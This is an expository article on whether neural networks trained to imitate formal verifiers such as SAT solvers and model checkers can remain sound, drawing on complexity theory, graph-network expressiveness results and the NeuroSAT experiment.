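# Can neural networks distilled from formal verifiers keep their soundness?

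## Soundness, verifiers and learned copies

A formal verifier is a program that uses logic or exhaustive analysis to check whether a system has a stated property, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track or that a chip's adder always returns the right sum. A verifier is sound if the system has the property whenever the verifier reports that it does. This guarantee can take a lot of computation, and a verifier may run for hours on one question or never finish. A small neural network can answer in about a millisecond, so researchers have trained networks on the output of verifiers, hoping to get nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the computation. Such a network is a learned copy (the literature also uses "surrogate"). Training it is a kind of distillation, which means teaching a model to reproduce the output of another that needs more computation.

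The provisional answer is that a neural network distilled from a formal verifier does not keep the verifier's soundness. Training pushes the network to agree with the verifier on examples, but even perfect agreement there guarantees nothing about untested inputs. Soundness can still be guaranteed if a small trusted program checks each answer or if someone proves a theorem about the finished network. The guarantee then comes from the check or the theorem, and distillation contributes only speed.

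### What verifiers take in and put out

A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment of values that makes the formula true. If one exists, the formula is satisfiable ("sat") and the solver returns the assignment. Otherwise, the formula is unsatisfiable ("unsat"). *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) gives the three-variable example (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and not (x₁ and x₂ and x₃). The first half rules out making every variable false, and the second half rules out making every variable true. Each of the other six assignments satisfies the formula. Good solvers can handle practical problems with millions of variables.

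A model checker takes a property and a description of a system as states and the possible moves between them. As *FuSeBMC v4* (2022) describes it, the standard algorithm explores every reachable state and tests the property in each. If the property fails in one, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is the sequence of states leading to the failure. Suppose the property is that two traffic lights at a road crossing are "never both green", and their controller moves only among red–red, green–red and red–green. The checker visits those three states, finds that the property is true in each, and outputs "holds". If a programmer adds a faulty move from green–red to green–green, the checker returns the path that ends at green–green.

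Theorem provers work on statements that can't be settled by checking every case. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" covers infinitely many cases, but its proof is one line: 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A prover takes a statement in a formal language, usually with a proof or hints from the user, and either accepts it as a theorem or fails. In the prover Isabelle, a small kernel checks every theorem, as Philipp notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), so users need to trust the kernel but not the much larger body of code that searches for proofs.

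### Soundness and completeness

Write x for a question, meaning a system together with a property, and V(x) for the verifier's answer.

- V is *sound* if, for every x, V(x) = "holds" implies that the property holds.
- V is *complete* if, for every x, the property's holding implies V(x) = "holds".

Each definition rules out one kind of error. A missed violation is an answer of "holds" for a property that fails, and a single one breaks soundness. A false alarm is a reported violation where there is none, which wastes engineers' time but doesn't affect soundness. Many tools can also answer "unknown", which doesn't affect soundness either. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, counts a solver as complete only if it never returns "unknown".

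In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues trace the word "sound" to logic, where it describes deductive systems that prove only valid arguments. They observe that among people who build bug finders, it came to mean finding every error of a certain class. The two uses agree if reporting no errors counts as claiming that the program has none of that class, because a tool that finds every such error makes that claim only when it is true.

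Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. An exercise in a University of Washington lecture is to find a trivial sound analysis and a trivial complete one. A program that reports a violation for every input is sound because it never wrongly answers "holds", and a program that always answers "holds" is complete, but neither is useful. The measure that matters for a learned copy is therefore how many safe systems it can clear without ever clearing an unsafe one.

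Real verifiers face a version of the same trade-off. No general analysis of programs in ordinary (Turing-complete) languages can be both sound and complete. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) bases its account of verification on it. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* adds that a method can be sound, complete, automatic and certain to terminate only if the program's memory is finite. Designers of verifiers usually keep soundness and give up some completeness. Testing gives up soundness instead, since a wrong program can pass every test. A learned copy of a verifier, trained and evaluated on examples, starts out much more like a test suite than like the verifier.

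### Why "unsat" means safe

Much practical verification runs through SAT solvers, and there the formula describes a bug. In bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps k, *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives the formula as

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ).

The formula is true when the system starts in a permitted state s₀, each step is a legal move, and the property P is false after k steps. A satisfying assignment gives a path to the failure. For the faulty crossing above, starting at green–red, the formula for k = 1 is sat and the assignment is "green–red, then green–green". If the formula is unsat, no path of exactly k steps ends in a violation, and the model checker moves on to the next k. Because paths beyond the bound could still contain a violation, the verifier described in *Software Verification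 with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) returns a positive verdict only if the bound covers every loop in the program to its end. If some loop could run longer, it returns "unknown".

The convention from here on follows this use: unsat means safe, and sat means that a bug exists.

| | Copy answers "unsat" | Copy answers "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula is unsat (no bug)** | correct | false alarm |
| **Formula is sat (bug exists)** | missed violation, soundness broken | correct |

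The original papers differ on which outcome they call positive. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) calls a state positive if it can lead to an unsafe one, so a missed violation is a false negative. *OCTAL* (Mukherjee and Yin, 2023) labels a system 1 if it satisfies its specification, so a missed violation is a false positive. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) uses "SAT" for a state that satisfies a requirement, which makes "sat" the safe answer. A low "false positive rate" can therefore be the crucial result in one paper and a minor one in another.

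### Evidence for sat and evidence for unsat

Anyone can check a sat answer by evaluating the formula on the given assignment, which takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length. An unsat answer is a claim about all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables, and it needs an accompanying proof because the answer alone contains nothing to check.

A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can be short. Philipp gives the four clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y). If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, which makes the second clause false, so x must be true. But then the third clause forces y to be true, which makes the fourth false. These two steps refute the formula, and a program that can follow such steps but not search for them can confirm the refutation.

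Other proofs are enormous. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the numbers 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². This is possible for n = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 bits, less than a kilobyte, is enough to show it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, took about two days on 800 processor cores to prove that it is impossible for n = 7,825, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Checking it took about four years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports a two-petabyte proof, ten times the size, that a colouring problem has no solution, and the 2019 survey says checking it took some 36 processor-years.

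Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, classifies some yes-or-no questions by which answers are easy to check. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP, and for systems encoded this way, so is "Is this system free of the bug?" A counterexample certifies a "no" to the bug question, but a proof of "yes" may take up 200 terabytes.

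No proof format can give every unsat formula a short proof unless NP and coNP are the same class, as Czerner, Krauss and colleagues point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026). Few complexity theorists expect the classes to be equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable), which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed as unsolved in late November.

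When a learned copy of a verifier answers "sat" and supplies an assignment, the user can check the assignment and catch a mistake immediately. But safety depends on the "unsat" answers, and for those the network gives only a single bit that the user has no way to check.

Conventional solvers and verifiers can also be unsound. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, that led to wrong unsat answers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every neural network verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's rounding and change their behaviour accordingly. But when a solver gives a wrong answer, it has departed from an algorithm that somebody has proved sound, and a developer can find and fix the faulty line. A learned copy has no such algorithm behind it.

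### Three ways to copy a verifier

Researchers want learned copies mostly because of state explosion. A system of ten components with ten states each has up to ten billion combined states, and an eleventh component multiplies that number by ten. A standard model checker also combines the system with an automaton (a small state machine) for the specification's negation, which multiplies their sizes. Mukherjee and Yin argue that conventional model checkers often take prohibitively long on large software projects, and they propose "trading off some amount of accuracy guarantees" for speed and scale.

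The other motive is real-time monitoring. Cairoli and colleagues want a running machine, such as a vehicle, to predict a coming violation early enough to switch to a failsafe mode. Full model checking at every moment would give an answer as precise as the model of the machine, but it usually takes too much computation. The networks of Phan and colleagues take about a millisecond per answer however hard the question is, which suits a control loop with a fixed deadline.

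The most common method is to copy the verifier's *verdicts*. Researchers draw many inputs at random, run the verifier on each, record its verdict as one bit, and train a network to predict that bit. Phan and colleagues did this for models of a spiking neuron, a pendulum and a quadcopter. Mukherjee and Yin did it for systems paired with temporal-logic specifications, and Selsam and colleagues did it for SAT formulas, with a network called NeuroSAT.

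Copying *numerical scores* gives the network more to learn from. Cairoli and colleagues use robustness, which measures how far a system's path could be disturbed before the verdict changed. For a point that must steer around obstacles, the score is the path's smallest clearance. If the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre, a path that comes within 1.3 metres of its centre scores 0.3, and one that comes within 0.9 metres scores −0.1. The sign of the score gives the verdict. Scores could be used to recover soundness if one could show that the network's error never exceeds some ε on *any* input, because a predicted score above ε would then guarantee a true score above zero. Training does not guarantee such a bound, because it lowers the average error over the examples, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in one region of the input space.

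A network can also learn to copy the verifier's *reasoning steps*. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on written-out traces of a SAT procedure that assumes a value, deduces what follows, and backtracks at a contradiction. The trained models handled formulas from unfamiliar random sources if the number of variables was one seen in training, but they failed to generalize to larger formulas. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a network that imitates only the choice of which variable to try next, while a conventional solver does the logic. Bad choices then slow the search, but the solver still determines the verdict.

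In all three forms, the copy inherits whatever its teacher could not decide. Cairoli and colleagues use tools for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The problem these tools address is undecidable, and none of them is both sound and complete. When a tool returns "unknown", the researchers assume the pessimistic answer. This errs in the right direction, but it affects only the labels, and the network may still get a label wrong.

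### Average accuracy and soundness

The copy is accurate if it agrees with the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε on an input x drawn from the training distribution, the random process that produced the examples. Soundness must hold for every x, including inputs that the distribution would almost never produce and inputs that an adversary chooses.

The results of Phan and colleagues are about as good as such results get, with accuracy between 99.82% and 100% and a rate of missed violations between 0 and 0.0007. They consider this acceptable "in many practical applications", and for some it may well be. But a monitor that queries the copy ten times a second does so 36,000 times an hour. At the highest reported rate, it would miss about 25 violations an hour if the machine encountered states in the same proportions as the test did. The true figure could be far lower or far higher, because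 the test states were spread evenly over the whole state space, while a working machine visits some regions constantly and others hardly ever.

Phan and colleagues divide the missed violations by all test states, including safe ones, so the resulting rate depends on how common unsafe states are. If only 1% of states were unsafe, a rate of 0.0007 would mean that the copy misses 7% of them, and a copy that answered "safe" to everything would be 99% accurate. Even if a test of 20,000 random states found no misses, the true rate could still be about one in 6,700 at 95% confidence.

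*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares small pieces of a language model with simple programs meant to describe them, first on a finite dataset and then with a solver over a whole bounded domain. Agreement on the dataset did not guarantee formal equivalence. In one case, the program chose a double quotation mark where the original piece chose a single one.

All these figures depend on the verifier, which supplies the right answers needed to measure a copy's accuracy. But people most want the copy for inputs on which the verifier runs out of time, and those inputs often have no answer to compare with. Developers of conventional neural network verifiers have the same difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) acknowledges that hard benchmark problems typically lack a known answer, so nobody can tell whether a "safe" verdict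 on them is right. One team in the competition addressed this with SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted answers. Some of its problems conceal a counterexample that standard search methods struggle to find. Every problem is sat, so any answer of "unsat" probably indicates a bug in the verifier.

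## What complexity theory and network theory rule out

More examples and a larger network usually make a learned copy of a SAT solver more accurate, but theory gives reasons to doubt that they would eventually make it exact. One theorem concerns the size an exact network would need, and another concerns the examples people can train it on. Both rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Other results need no conjecture but apply only to graph neural networks, the usual design for learned SAT solvers.

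### The size of an exact network

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time program for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, which would make P equal NP.

A graph neural network such as NeuroSAT uses the same weights for formulas of every size. If one decided SAT correctly for every formula, and its number of message-passing rounds grew only polynomially with formula size, it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT. Therefore, unless P = NP, no such network with polynomially many rounds can exactly copy a solver that is correct on every formula.

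One way around this is to train a new, larger network for each input length. Complexity theorists study this approach using circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations called gates. A network with a fixed input length and weights of limited precision is equivalent to a circuit whose number of gates is polynomial in the number of operations the network performs. The class P/poly contains the questions for which a polynomial-size circuit exists at every input length. The definition places no limit on how long it takes to find the circuits, so SAT would be in P/poly if polynomial-size networks could solve it exactly at every input length, however long they took to train. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would imply that SAT is outside P/poly.

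The main reason to think that such networks don't exist is a 1980 proof by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton that if SAT is in P/poly, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating phrases of "there is" and "for every" they use. "Is there an input that crashes the program?" uses one. "Is there a controller setting that keeps the system safe for every sequence of events?" uses two. There is no limit to the number of phrases, and each extra one appears to allow harder questions. A collapse to the second level would mean that a question with a hundred phrases always has an equivalent with two, and few complexity theorists expect that.

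The proof uses the small network to remove a phrase from questions such as "for every b, is there a c such that φ(b, c) is true?", where φ is a logical formula.

1. For any particular b, the rest is a SAT question about c.
2. An exact SAT network can also find c. Set the first variable of c to true and ask the network whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If the answer is "unsat", set the variable to false instead. Doing the same for each variable in turn gives a complete assignment.
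3. The original question therefore has the same answer as "is there a network such that, for every b, this procedure finds a c that makes φ(b, c) true?" A faulty network can't cause a wrong "yes", because evaluating φ exposes any bad assignment.
4. "For every … there is" has become "there is … for every". In a question with three phrases, two neighbouring "there is" phrases now merge into one, leaving two. Longer questions shrink in the same way.

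Step 3 works only if the network is small, because each phrase in the hierarchy may refer only to objects of polynomial length.

The theorem is about how network size grows, so it doesn't rule out an exact network for formulas of up to, say, 200 variables. Even a size that grows faster than every polynomial can be manageable at large n. For example, 1.001ⁿ is only about 22,000 at n = 10,000. The theorem also applies only to networks that are correct on every input, so it doesn't rule out one that is right on 99.9% of some collection of formulas.

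The conjectures behind this argument were still open in late 2026, although proofs of related ones had begun to appear. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a square table of numbers but without the minus signs. This doesn't settle the question for neural networks, which also contain thresholds and need only output yes or no.

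*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and quotes Aaronson's feeling that a proof "is not far". The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks a proof still needs new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out an exact network with one set of weights for all input sizes. Ruling out a separate network for each size would require proving the stronger statement that NP is not contained in P/poly.

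### Finding the errors

*Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (Pich, 2020) summarises two results that make it doubtful that a small network's errors would be too rare for anyone to encounter. If they were that rare, a theorem that every small network errs somewhere would matter less.

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma showed that if P ≠ NP, an efficient procedure can take the description of any fast program for SAT and list at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong. The number three comes from the one-variable-at-a-time search in step 2 above. If the program outputs "sat" for a formula but "unsat" both when the next variable is set to true and when it is set to false, at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The procedure starts the search by writing the statement "this program errs on some formula of length n" as a SAT formula and running the program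 on it. Either the program gets this formula wrong, or the search leads to an error on another formula.

Atserias later showed that an attacker may not need the description. Under the somewhat stronger assumption that randomised programs can't solve NP problems quickly either, an efficient procedure that can only submit formulas and read the solver's answers has at least a 1/8 chance of producing a set of formulas that includes one the solver gets wrong. Both results describe behaviour as formulas grow, and the formulas they produce may be far too large to use against a real network. However, researchers have also found errors in trained solvers by making small changes to ordinary formulas.

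Lipton and Young proved that if a function is too hard for circuits of size about nᵏ⁺¹, there is a list of roughly nᵏ inputs, which they call anticheckers, on which *every* circuit of size nᵏ errs at least a third of the time. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, such lists exist for SAT at every choice of k. A network that scored 99.9% on its training distribution could score at most 67% on the list, where coin-flipping would score about 50%. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find the list, but it means that no accuracy figure carries over from one distribution to all others.

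None of these results indicates whether the errors are missed violations or false alarms, so they don't exclude a sound copy.

### The source of the training examples

Even a large enough network with an ideal training method needs formulas labelled with correct answers, and supplying them is a separate obstacle. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that if NP ≠ coNP, any polynomial-time generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier sub-problem.

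A generator here is a randomized program that outputs an input together with its correct label. A very simple generator for satisfiable formulas picks a random assignment, then draws random clauses and keeps only those that are true under that assignment. Every formula it produces is satisfiable, so it knows the label without solving the formula. For unsatisfiable formulas, a generator could start with a small contradiction, such as the four clauses on x and y in the previous section, and hide it among other clauses.

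The proof uses the generator's coin flips as a certificate. Anyone who knows the flips behind a labeled formula can rerun the generator with them and confirm that it outputs the same formula and label. Because the generator runs in polynomial time, the list of flips is short and the rerun is quick. So every formula the generator can produce has a short, checkable proof of its label, whether the label is "sat" or "unsat".

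If the generator could produce every unsat formula, every unsat formula would have a short certificate, which would put unsatisfiability in NP and make NP equal to coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, the generator misses infinitely many unsat formulas, whatever its coin flips. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the generator as a list. When restricted to formulas the generator can produce, the problem has short certificates for both answers, so it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

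This affects safety verdicts because the missing formulas include unsatisfiable ones, which represent systems without the bug. They are missing because the systems' safety has no short explanation that a generator could build in. A copy that was never trained on such a formula has had no chance to learn how it differs from a satisfiable formula that looks similar.

An easier problem can still be hard. For example, a generator could multiply two large random primes and pose the question of whether the product has a factor below some bound. It can compute the answer from the primes, but nobody has published a fast method for answering without them. The theorem also doesn't cover how a network behaves on formulas outside the generator's range. A network could in principle learn a rule that works on those formulas too, but its training and test scores would give no evidence of it.

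Yehuda and colleagues tested the practical effect on a database problem called conjunctive query containment. A conjunctive query asks for the records that meet several conditions at once. One query is contained in another if, for every possible database, its results are all among the other's results. For example, "people with a parent who is a doctor and lives in Paris" is contained in "people with a parent who is a doctor". Deciding containment is NP-complete in general, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is hard because different conditions can refer to the same unknown person or thing in complicated patterns.

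Their network was much more accurate on new examples from the generator that produced its training data than on the full space of query pairs. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore depended on patterns specific to that generator. A developer who followed the normal procedure of testing only on the generator's output would not have detected the lower accuracy on the full space.

The theorem covers only generators that run in polynomial time, but distillation from a verifier doesn't require a fast generator, since the developer can draw formulas at random and let a slow, exact solver label them. Yehuda and colleagues reply that an exact solver for a hard problem may need exponential time, so it can label only small inputs or a small number of inputs, and the labelled examples are then sparse in the space the network is supposed to cover.

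That space is very large. There are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ formulas with 100 variables and 426 clauses of three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation), which is about the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas are hardest. More than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ remain even if formulas that differ only in the names and signs of their variables count as the same, so a training set of a billion would cover a negligible fraction. But sparseness alone doesn't rule out learning. Image classifiers also learn from a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they succeed because the images people care about share regularities. Karp and Lipton's theorem addresses whether SAT has regularities that a small network could learn, so the reply about sparse examples adds a practical difficulty to that theorem rather than a second impossibility proof.

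In practice, developers stop the solver after a time limit and discard the unfinished formulas. If the limit grows polynomially with the formula's length, the random draw and the solver together form a polynomial-time generator, so the original theorem applies again. The training set then contains only formulas that the verifier could already settle within the limit, although the main purpose of the copy was to handle those it couldn't.

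### Two formulas that a graph network cannot tell apart

Everything so far would apply to any kind of network. Graph neural networks have an additional weakness that involves no conjecture and appears in formulas small enough to solve by hand. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, start with a pair of formulas on three variables:

| Requirement | Clauses in the satisfiable formula | Clauses in the unsatisfiable formula |
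|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₃ | (x₁ or not x₃), (not x₁ or x₃) | the same |
| x₁ ≠ x₂ | (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂) | the same |
| x₂ ≠ x₃ in one, x₂ = x₃ in the other | (x₂ or x₃), (not x₂ or not x₃) | (x₂ or not x₃), (not x₂ or x₃) |

In the satisfiable formula, x₁ equals x₃ and x₂ has the opposite value, so true–false–true and false–true–false both satisfy it. In the unsatisfiable one, x₁ equals x₃ and x₃ equals x₂, so x₁ equals x₂, which contradicts the second row.

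Researchers give the network a formula as a graph, with one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of link joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins each literal to its negation. The nodes have no names, because the answer shouldn't depend on how the variables are named. All literal nodes therefore start in one state and all clause nodes in another. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' states with its own, using the same rule as all other nodes of its kind. After the last round, the network pools all the states and outputs a verdict.

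Both graphs have six literal nodes and six clause nodes. Every literal is in exactly two clauses, and every clause contains exactly two literals. In the first round, each literal node receives two clause states and one literal state (from its negation), and each clause node receives two literal states. All six literal nodes get identical input, so their states remain identical to one another. The same is true of the six clause nodes, and of both groups in every later round. At the end, the network pools six copies of one state and six of another. These states are the same for both formulas, so the network has to give both the same verdict.

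In the satisfiable formula's graph, the links between literals and clauses form a single ring of twelve nodes, passing through x₁, not x₃, not x₂, not x₁, x₃ and x₂ before returning to x₁. In the unsatisfiable formula's graph, they form two separate rings of six. But every position on a ring looks like every other, and if a node receives only its neighbours' states, those states don't reveal how long its ring is.

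If the network can't distinguish a satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one, answering "unsat" to both misses a violation, and answering "sat" to both raises a false alarm. A sound network must therefore answer "sat" to every formula it can't distinguish from a satisfiable one. More training can't help, because the argument holds for any weights and any number of rounds.

Every clause in these formulas has two literals, and a short conventional program can decide any such formula exactly and quickly. The network fails on them because of how it processes a formula, not because they are hard to solve.

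### Weisfeiler–Leman tests

The general tool for this kind of argument is the Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) test, a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart. It starts by colouring the nodes and then repeatedly replaces each node's colour with a more detailed one:

new colour of v = (old colour of v, collection of the colours of v's neighbours),

where the collection records how many neighbours have each colour. It stops when a further round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes. If the two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, the test has distinguished them. A message-passing network computes its states in the same pattern, so it can't separate two graphs that the WL test leaves alike.

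Peltonen and Wattenhofer extend the three-variable example to a class they call 3-regular SAT, in which each literal appears in exactly three clauses and each clause contains exactly three literals. The WL test can't distinguish any two of these formulas with the same number of variables, so a network's answer can depend only on that number. Yet the class is NP-complete, and converting an ordinary formula with three-literal clauses into a 3-regular one increases its size only polynomially. If at least one 3-regular formula of a given size is satisfiable, a sound network has to answer "sat" for every formula of that size, so it can't certify any of the safe systems they encode.

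A stronger test doesn't fully solve this problem. The k-dimensional version, k-WL, colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes and can detect more structure. Researchers have built networks that match it for small k, but they need a lot of computation because a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered groups of three. Peltonen and Wattenhofer's main theorem is that no fixed k is enough. For every n, they construct two formulas, one satisfiable and the other not, that even the n-dimensional test can't distinguish. The numbers of variables and clauses in these formulas are proportional to n.

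The construction encodes a puzzle about one-way streets. For example, if four towns have a road between each pair, all six roads must be made one-way so that each town has an even number of outgoing roads. In one solution, three roads run from A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other three lead into D. A, B and C then have two outgoing roads each, and D has none.

If one road is "twisted", so that it has to count as outgoing at both ends or at neither, the total number of outgoing roads becomes seven or five. Four even numbers can't add up to an odd number, so the puzzle has no solution. Around each town, however, the twisted puzzle looks just like the original. They differ only in the total, which depends on the whole map. Peltonen and Wattenhofer use much larger maps, so well connected that removing a few towns can't break them into small pieces. On such maps, a test that compares groups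 of towns can't cover enough of the map at once to tell the two puzzles apart, unless the groups are very large.

They also point out that these formulas resemble the Tseitin formulas, which are known to need extremely long proofs in resolution, the style of reasoning behind most conventional SAT solvers. A conventional solver may therefore struggle with them too, but it would run for a long time or give up, whereas the network would return a wrong verdict on one of the two in its usual few milliseconds. A method designed for odd-and-even constraints solves them easily.

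The WL limit does not follow from SAT's being NP-hard. Peltonen and Wattenhofer call this inference a common misconception and give a counterexample. Planar SAT, which is restricted to formulas whose graphs can be drawn without crossing lines, is NP-complete, but the four-dimensional WL test can distinguish all planar formulas. A network as expressive as that test receives enough information to decide planar SAT, though it would still face the limit on size. A standard conversion makes ordinary formulas planar, but it adds nine variables and 20 clauses for every crossing. A graph with a million crossings would gain nine million variables, so the conversion isn't a practical way around the WL limit.

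### Random formulas and competition formulas

To find out how often this limit matters beyond artificial formulas, Peltonen and Wattenhofer ran the WL test on satisfiable formulas and added to each the requirement that literals with the same colour have the same value. A standard network must meet this requirement because it can't treat same-coloured nodes differently. If the stricter formula has no solution, no standard network can output a satisfying assignment for the original. The three-variable formula fails this check because all six literals have the same colour, so x₁ would have to equal its own negation.

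Random formulas nearly always passed. For those with three literals per clause, three rounds of colouring were almost always enough, even with about 5,000 variables. In about 40% of all random formulas, the test eventually gave every literal its own colour. The few failures were in families that encode graph puzzles, where two nodes can be interchangeable even though they have to differ in any solution. In one such family, 2% of the formulas failed.

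Results were very different for formulas from the International SAT Competition. Of 448 satisfiable formulas from 2020 to 2025, only 234 (52%) passed. Failures occurred in 38 of the 69 families and included 28 of 35 scheduling formulas, 23 of 42 in the main cryptography group, both hardware model-checking formulas and the only software verification formula. The last two categories are tiny, but they are the kind of problem for which people want copies of verifiers. Engineers build systems out of repeated parts, and this repetition makes nodes look alike.

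The sample leans towards hard formulas, since the organisers choose them to challenge solvers and some are deliberately awkward. The check also concerns finding an assignment, and a network might give the right one-bit verdict on a formula even if it can't express the assignment. But passing the check shows only that the necessary information is available to the network, which may still not learn to use it in training.

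Peltonen and Wattenhofer note that researchers often train learned solvers on random formulas because these are easy to generate. Training and testing can therefore omit the symmetrical structures on which a network is certain to fail.

### Labels as a way out

A conventional solver fixes some variables to true or false as it works, which marks their nodes and makes them look different from the others. Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that marking a few nodes isn't enough for a standard network to distinguish the formulas in their pairs. A solver can fix a number of variables proportional to the formula's size, and a matching choice in the other formula still leaves the two indistinguishable to the network. A network that guides such a search may therefore be unable to distinguish a branch that contains a solution from one that doesn't.

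Giving *every* node its own random label escapes the WL limit. Once all the nodes have different colours, another round of colouring records exactly which node is linked to which. Peltonen and Wattenhofer use this in their proof about random formulas. In the three-variable pair, a node could send its label round the ring and get it back after it had passed three literals in the unsatisfiable formula and six in the satisfiable one. Transformers that read a formula as text, like those of Pan and colleagues, get a similar benefit from the variables' names.

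With labels added, the verdict can depend on them, even though they have no meaning. The same formula might get "sat" under one labelling and "unsat" under another. A sound copy would have to be right under every labelling, and even ten labels can be ordered in more than three million ways. Taking a vote over several random labellings would make the answers more stable, but the result would only probably be right, and only if the errors don't occur under most labellings. Labels don't avoid the limit on size either, because a randomised network of polynomial size that was reliable on every formula could be turned into an ordinary circuit of polynomial size, to which Karp and Lipton's theorem would apply.

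### Copies that theory permits

These results all allow a copy that is sound but incomplete. For example, resolution derives the clause (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). A procedure can apply resolution repeatedly, keep only clauses of at most three literals, and answer "unsat" if it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The number of possible clauses with at most three literals grows only as the cube of the number of variables, so the procedure finishes in polynomial time. It never answers "unsat" to a satisfiable formula, and a network of polynomial size could carry out the same steps.

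Such a network would clear many safe systems and leave others undecided, including any whose safety depends on a long chain of wide clauses. If P ≠ NP, every fast and sound copy leaves infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas undecided. Theory doesn't determine how many of these an engineer would encounter, so a sound copy could still be very useful. But a network designed to carry out proved steps is sound because of the proof, and ordinary training on verdicts doesn't distinguish it from equally accurate networks that miss a few violations.

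A copy can also be exact on a restricted family of inputs. When every clause has at most two literals, SAT is in P, and small exact networks exist. Networks can also represent some simple forms of logical deduction, and researchers have proved that the language model BERT can represent one of them, forward chaining. A copy like those of Phan and colleagues, built for a single machine with a fixed number of sensor readings, always takes inputs of the same size, so theorems about growing inputs don't apply to it.

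The user then needs to know that each new input belongs to the family. If the family is formulas with two-literal clauses, a trivial program can check this by counting the literals in each clause. No program can exactly check membership in "formulas like the ones in the training set", because that family has no definition.

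## Experiments with copies of SAT solvers

The theorems above do not rule out a small network that decides every 40-variable formula correctly. Experiments can test whether ordinary training on a solver's verdicts produces such a network, and the best-known experiment is NeuroSAT. Selsam and colleagues built it in 2018 to study how far neural networks can learn precise logical reasoning, and did not propose it as a replacement for a solver. It is a very pure case of distillation because the network learned only from the solver's one-bit verdict on each formula.

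### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT passes messages over the graph of literals and clauses described in the previous section. Each node's state is a list of 128 numbers. In every round, NeuroSAT first updates the clause states, then uses the new clause states to update the literal states.

After the last round, a small network turns each literal's state into a number, the literal's vote. The answer is "sat" if the average vote is positive and "unsat" if it is negative. An average far from zero means high confidence. Training adjusts the weights so that the average vote agrees with the solver's bit.

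Networks can often use crude statistics, such as the number of clauses per variable, to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. To prevent this, Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on pairs of nearly identical formulas. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, running the conventional solver MiniSat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It keeps that formula and a satisfiable twin, made by negating one literal in the last clause.

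The twin is always satisfiable. The formula had a solution before the last clause was added, and that solution must make every literal in the last clause false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. Negating one of these literals makes it true, so the old solution satisfies the twin. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand places where a literal appears, and the twins differ in only one of them.

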